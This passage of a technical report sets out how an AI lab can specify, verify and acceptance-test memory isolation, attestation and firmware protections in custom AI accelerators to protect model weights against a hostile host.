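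Their wording on memory isolation is clearer than most. The accelerator must block the host's access to sensitive memory "via DMA or other mechanism", and it must control the settings itself, with even a fully privileged host unable to override them. But an engineer would still have to ask whether this applies while the chip is resetting, what the chip should do with a forbidden request, and how much the protection may slow the chip down.

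The table below turns that wording into a specification with six parts. The figures are examples, which a buyer would have to negotiate.

| Part | Requirement for memory isolation |
|---|---|
| Asset | Weights, prompts, intermediate results and keys, wherever the accelerator holds them unencrypted |
| Attacker | Someone who controls the whole host, including its drivers, its management controller and the CPU's protected environment, and who can reset the accelerator at any moment |
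| Guarantee | While an area of memory is locked, nothing outside the accelerator can read or change it by any route. Only the accelerator can unlock it, after erasing or encrypting the contents |
| Permitted cost | At most 1% less throughput on an agreed workload with the lock on, and no measurable loss with it off |
| Failure behaviour | Refuse and record each forbidden request. If the lock's state is uncertain, stop work and erase the keys and unencrypted data before the host regains access |
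| Evidence | A description of the design, results of tests and proofs, an independent review, and tools for the buyer's own tests |

The most important detail is that the attacker controls the CPU's protected environment. Without it, a vendor could satisfy the requirement with a design like the H100's, which trusts that environment. The guarantee does not specify how the circuit should work, because the vendor's engineers are better placed to decide that. But it covers every route, so the vendor cannot meet it by blocking DMA while leaving a debugging port open.

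A requirement that limits overhead has to specify the workload. Dhar and colleagues measured an overhead of 16% for short inputs and less than 1% for long ones on the same model, so a vendor and a buyer who had agreed only on "1%" could each cite measurements to support opposite claims about whether the limit was met.

The requirement treats a blocked request differently from a broken lock. The chip refuses a forbidden read without erasing the weights, because otherwise a faulty driver could ruin a training run. If the chip cannot verify that the lock works, continuing is too dangerous, so it erases the weights. A hostile host could trigger the erasure on purpose, but it could already disrupt the run by cutting the power. The Open Compute Project similarly says that a failed secure boot check need not leave the device permanently unusable, but should trigger a recovery policy.

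A buyer can take part of the wording from existing standards. AMD says that TDISP requires devices to isolate a virtual machine's data from host software, and Cadence, which makes chip-design software, lists the protocol's four states as unlocked, locked, running and error. A buyer could cite those states and then add its own, stricter definition of the attacker.

A device may comply with a standard yet lack important security features if the standard makes them optional. The CXL Consortium's *Compliance Chapter Updates for TSP ECN* (2024) sets out tests for CXL, another link between processors and devices. It notes that almost all of the security features in the CXL specification are optional, and provides a table of those that confidential computing requires. A contract should list the optional features the buyer needs. It could also copy the format of the tests, which specify what the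 device must support before testing and the criteria for passing and failing.

### What to ask for at each stage

The vendor can show the buyer different things as the design progresses, and the buyer's chances of changing the chip shrink.

| Stage | What the buyer should ask for | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Written agreement on all six parts, for a named chip generation | Everything, including whether to build the feature |
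| Architecture review | A map of every route into memory, showing which circuit checks each one and who controls its settings | Interfaces, the position of the checks, and the area and power set aside for them |
| Pre-silicon verification | The test plan, its results, the assumptions behind any proofs, and a list of unresolved faults | Details of the logic, at the price of repeating tests. A large new circuit would probably delay tape-out |
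| First silicon | Samples for the buyer's own attacks, and a list of known faults | Firmware, and limited parts of the circuits or boot ROM through a new stepping |
| Acceptance | Production chips with the same stepping and firmware that the vendor tested | Firmware and settings. Otherwise the buyer can only refuse the chips or restrict their use |

The map of routes comes from SA-17, which requires the developer to produce a design specification and a security architecture. These documents must describe the security functions accurately and completely, show which component performs each one, and explain how they work together. Thiergart and colleagues add little to this control beyond referring the reader to NIST's supply chain guidance and recommending designs that allow for several suppliers.

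A buyer should ask for much more than that. Without NVIDIA's design documents, Gu and colleagues could count the H100 registers that stayed readable in confidential mode but could not tell what most of them were for. A customer with a proper SA-17 document could look up each register's purpose and challenge any that seemed unnecessary. If the customer did this during the architecture review, the vendor could still close the register off.

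The main contractor for a custom chip may not build everything on that map. Under SR-3(3), another control in the standard, the main contractor's security requirements also go into its subcontracts. A lab needs this if its chip uses another company's switches or circuit boards, because a management controller on the board might allow access to memory in a way the chip's designers did not consider.

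### Evidence before the chip exists

Threat modelling comes before the other methods because it determines what they check for. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023) calls for a threat model that covers the security objectives, the attackers and their abilities, every point they could attack, and the assets that need protection. For memory isolation, the points of attack include DMA, control registers, debugging ports, links from other accelerators, and the error reports a chip produces when it crashes.

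Hasan and colleagues followed the process from threat model to test for the NVDLA module described earlier. Their AI workflow first listed the module's assets, such as the data being written and the logic that chooses its destination. It then matched them to known types of weakness in a public catalogue and picked out insufficiently fine-grained access control as the main threat. The resulting plan had five tests with 31 requests between them:

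- one write to a memory interface;
- three writes to other units that can reach memory;
- one read;
- a scan of 18 addresses, one of them unused;
- eight writes in quick succession.

The module accepted all 31 requests and never signalled that it was not ready for more. Besides adding the sender's privileges to each request, Hasan and colleagues suggest controlling access before requests reach the module, or making the module accept a request only after an authorisation check. They would rather check requests at this one entrance than change every unit behind it.

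The simulation mostly confirmed what was already clear from the request format. The format had no field for privileges, so the tests could not include an authorised request. A memory lock needs tests with both authorised and forbidden requests, because a broken chip that refused everything would pass if engineers sent only forbidden ones.

The study is more useful as an example of how to connect a threat to a test. Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical near-term uses of AI, because engineers can review a structured plan against the threat model. They are more cautious about AI-written formal properties, which help only if they compile, run correctly and meaningfully constrain the design.

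Simulation runs a software model of the circuits, so engineers can inspect any signal at any moment, but it is slow. Emulation configures special hardware to behave like the future chip, and is fast enough to start the real firmware and driver. Engineers can then test events such as resetting the accelerator halfway through a transfer. Neither method can cover every case. The NVDLA's 50-bit request can take 2⁵⁰ values, so trying each once at a million per second would take about 36 years, and could still miss the many attacks that depend on a sequence of requests.

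Formal proof can cover all the sequences at once. Imagine two copies of the accelerator that differ only in what their locked memory contains, and a host that sends both of them the same requests. The design keeps the secret if, for every possible sequence of requests,

what the host observes from copy 1 = what the host observes from copy 2

This property covers error reports and forgotten registers even though it doesn't list them. It needs exceptions for the encrypted answers, which will differ, and for their length and timing, which may differ too. Each exception is a possible leak, so the buyer should read the list closely.

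Proofs have their own weaknesses. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, a review by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, describes the methods available before manufacture as hard to scale and generally unable to deal with several attacks in combination. Engineers may therefore prove the property only for the circuit that checks requests, and assume that no other circuit can reach the memory. The buyer should ask how the vendor tested that assumption. A proof can also succeed even though the protection never takes effect. For example, "the host cannot read locked memory" is true of a design in which the memory never locks.

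According to NIST's *Hardware Security*, engineers can accurately measure the information a chip leaks through its power use only after manufacture, by recording millions of traces. NIST plans to develop better estimates for earlier stages. Until it succeeds, a contract that requires resistance to attacks exploiting this leakage should specify who pays for a new stepping if the first chips fail.

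### Independent review

Customers have good reason to want someone other than the vendor to check that security requirements are met. Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* explains that many data-centre operators used to arrange their own firmware audits, which often gave assurance to only one cloud provider. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project on the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme so that several customers could rely on the same review.

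A basic S.A.F.E. review covers the boot ROM, the firmware and the architecture. A wider review adds the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, including encrypted links, and the most demanding review adds resistance to physical attacks. NCC Group, an approved reviewer, audited Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware under the programme. The Open Compute Project encourages vendors to bring in reviewers early, while they are defining the architecture, and again at major milestones, to avoid rewriting code or remaking the chip.

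Buyers still need their own criteria because a device neither passes nor fails these reviews, as Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) stress in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. The vendor chooses the reviewer, but the programme must approve it and the vendor must not control it. The public report lists the vulnerabilities only briefly, while the vendor receives the detailed version, probably under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor also need not publish reviews made during development, so a buyer that wants to see them should require access in the contract.

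Since January 2026, a companion specification, S.O.L.I.D., has provided requirements for reviewers to check devices against. *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article that promotes the test company Keysight's review service, lists requirements such as firmware signatures that resist quantum computers and roots of trust that resist side-channel attacks and deliberately induced faults. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway. The article's examples do not include memory isolation controlled by the accelerator, so a lab aiming for SL5 would have to add its own requirement.

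### Testing the chips before acceptance

SR-5(2) covers assessment before acceptance. Thiergart and colleagues want the buyer to test a sample of accelerators to verify that memory isolation blocks host access, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

To test isolation, the buyer fills part of the accelerator's memory with a known pattern and locks it. A test program on the host then tries to read and overwrite the pattern by every route on the SA-17 map, including during resets, crashes and changes of power state. The program has to bypass the vendor's driver, because the driver might block forbidden requests and make the accelerator look safer than it is. The program should also run once with the memory unlocked. If it cannot find the pattern in that run, it is faulty and its other results are unreliable. Repeating the test with a different pattern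 may show whether anything the host can read depends on the locked data, even if the data has been altered.

For attestation, the buyer first confirms that the verifier accepts a genuine chip with approved firmware. The verifier should reject an old reply, a reply from outdated firmware and one signed with a revoked key. The buyer must also check what happens after a rejection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU as releasing its session keys only after the attestation has proved valid. A tester could confirm this by making attestation fail and checking whether the GPU still releases the keys.

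For the firmware test, the buyer has full control of the host and tries to install an approved version with one bit changed. The chip should refuse it, along with any firmware signed with the wrong key. To test rollback protection, the buyer also tries to install an old version whose signature is still valid, which the chip should refuse too.

One existing tool, the *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, tests devices against SPDM, IDE and TDISP, the standards for attestation, link encryption and device isolation. Its tests follow specifications written for a trusted CPU, so a lab would need further tests in which the CPU is hostile.

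Tests on real chips run at full speed, but engineers can see less of what happens inside the chip than they can in a simulation. Islam and colleagues add that penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, depends heavily on the specialists' skill, especially with attacks nobody has seen before. The buyer should therefore set aside time for open-ended attacks on a few samples, in addition to the agreed tests.

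### How many chips to test

The standard specifies "a sample" but not its size, which should depend on what the buyer is looking for. A design flaw is present in every chip with the same circuits and firmware, so attacking three chips thoroughly is far more useful than running a quick test on 300. Tampering during delivery may affect only a few chips, so the buyer has to test enough of them to find one that was altered.

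If a share p of the chips is bad and the buyer picks n at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones is about (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one with 95% probability when 1% are bad, the buyer needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 chips. This assumes that the test recognises every bad chip. If it recognises only half of them, the buyer needs about twice as many.

| Share of bad chips | Sample if the test catches all of them | Sample if the test catches half |
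|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Sampling works reasonably well against counterfeits or widespread tampering, but poorly against a spy who alters a single chip, which the attacker SL5 is meant to stop might well do. In an order of 10,000 chips, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including the altered one, and the buyer would have to test 9,500 to reach 95%.

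The buyer can run automated checks of attestation and firmware on every accelerator and save the slower tests for a sample. The automated checks would not reveal a probe added inside the package. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware. If inspection destroys the chip, a sample of 299 at the earlier price of $30,000 each would cost about $9 million, or 3% of the price of a 10,000-chip order. The lab could also assign chips to servers at random after delivery, so that an attacker cannot know in advance which chips will hold the most valuable model.

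If someone at the factory adds a backdoor to the masks, every chip made from them will contain it, just as every chip would contain a design flaw. Testing more chips will therefore not help find it. The vendor would have to compare the circuits in a finished chip with the approved design, which is slow and usually destroys the chip.

### Leaving room for later changes

A lab that writes requirements in 2027 for a chip it will still use in the 2030s cannot know exactly what it will need. Requirements for security products can change quickly. A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for evaluating a type of product. One for dedicated security components first appeared in September 2020, and by November 2025 it had reached version 2.1, which added quantum-resistant cryptography (copy held by sec-certs, 2025).

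Designers can prepare by building enforcement into circuits and leaving policy to firmware. A circuit can check every request against a table, while the firmware decides which areas of memory the table protects. Huawei's 910A had this arrangement, which is why researchers could later give it stronger isolation without changing the silicon. However, anyone who can sign firmware can also weaken the policy.

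The buyer can limit this danger by having the most important rule built into the hardware. For example, a circuit could clear an area of memory before unlocking it for the host, regardless of the firmware's instructions. Encrypted results would then need a separate output area. The lab could also require new firmware to carry both its own signature and the vendor's. An attacker who stole the vendor's key could not then install new firmware, though the need for the lab's approval might delay an urgent repair.

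Designers can also reserve hardware hooks for features that aren't fully specified yet, such as spare fuses, empty key slots or unused bits in each internal request. If the NVDLA's request format had included spare bits, a later version could have used them to carry the sender's privileges without widening every connection, though the chip would still need circuits to check them. A hook that engineers never finish testing may give an attacker a way in, so it should be disabled by default, and the buyer should be able to disable it permanently by burning a fuse.

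Replaceable cryptography is most valuable for signatures and key agreement, where a new algorithm can run on a small processor. The boot ROM is difficult because its signature check is permanent. Designers can include two algorithms, but an attacker might then force the chip to accept the weaker one, so the chip needs a fuse that can permanently disable an algorithm. Encryption on the links between accelerators is harder to replace because it has to run in dedicated circuits. AES with 256-bit keys should remain secure against the quantum computers that experts expect, so a lab can reasonably accept a fixed encryption engine for the links and ask for key agreement that can be changed in firmware.
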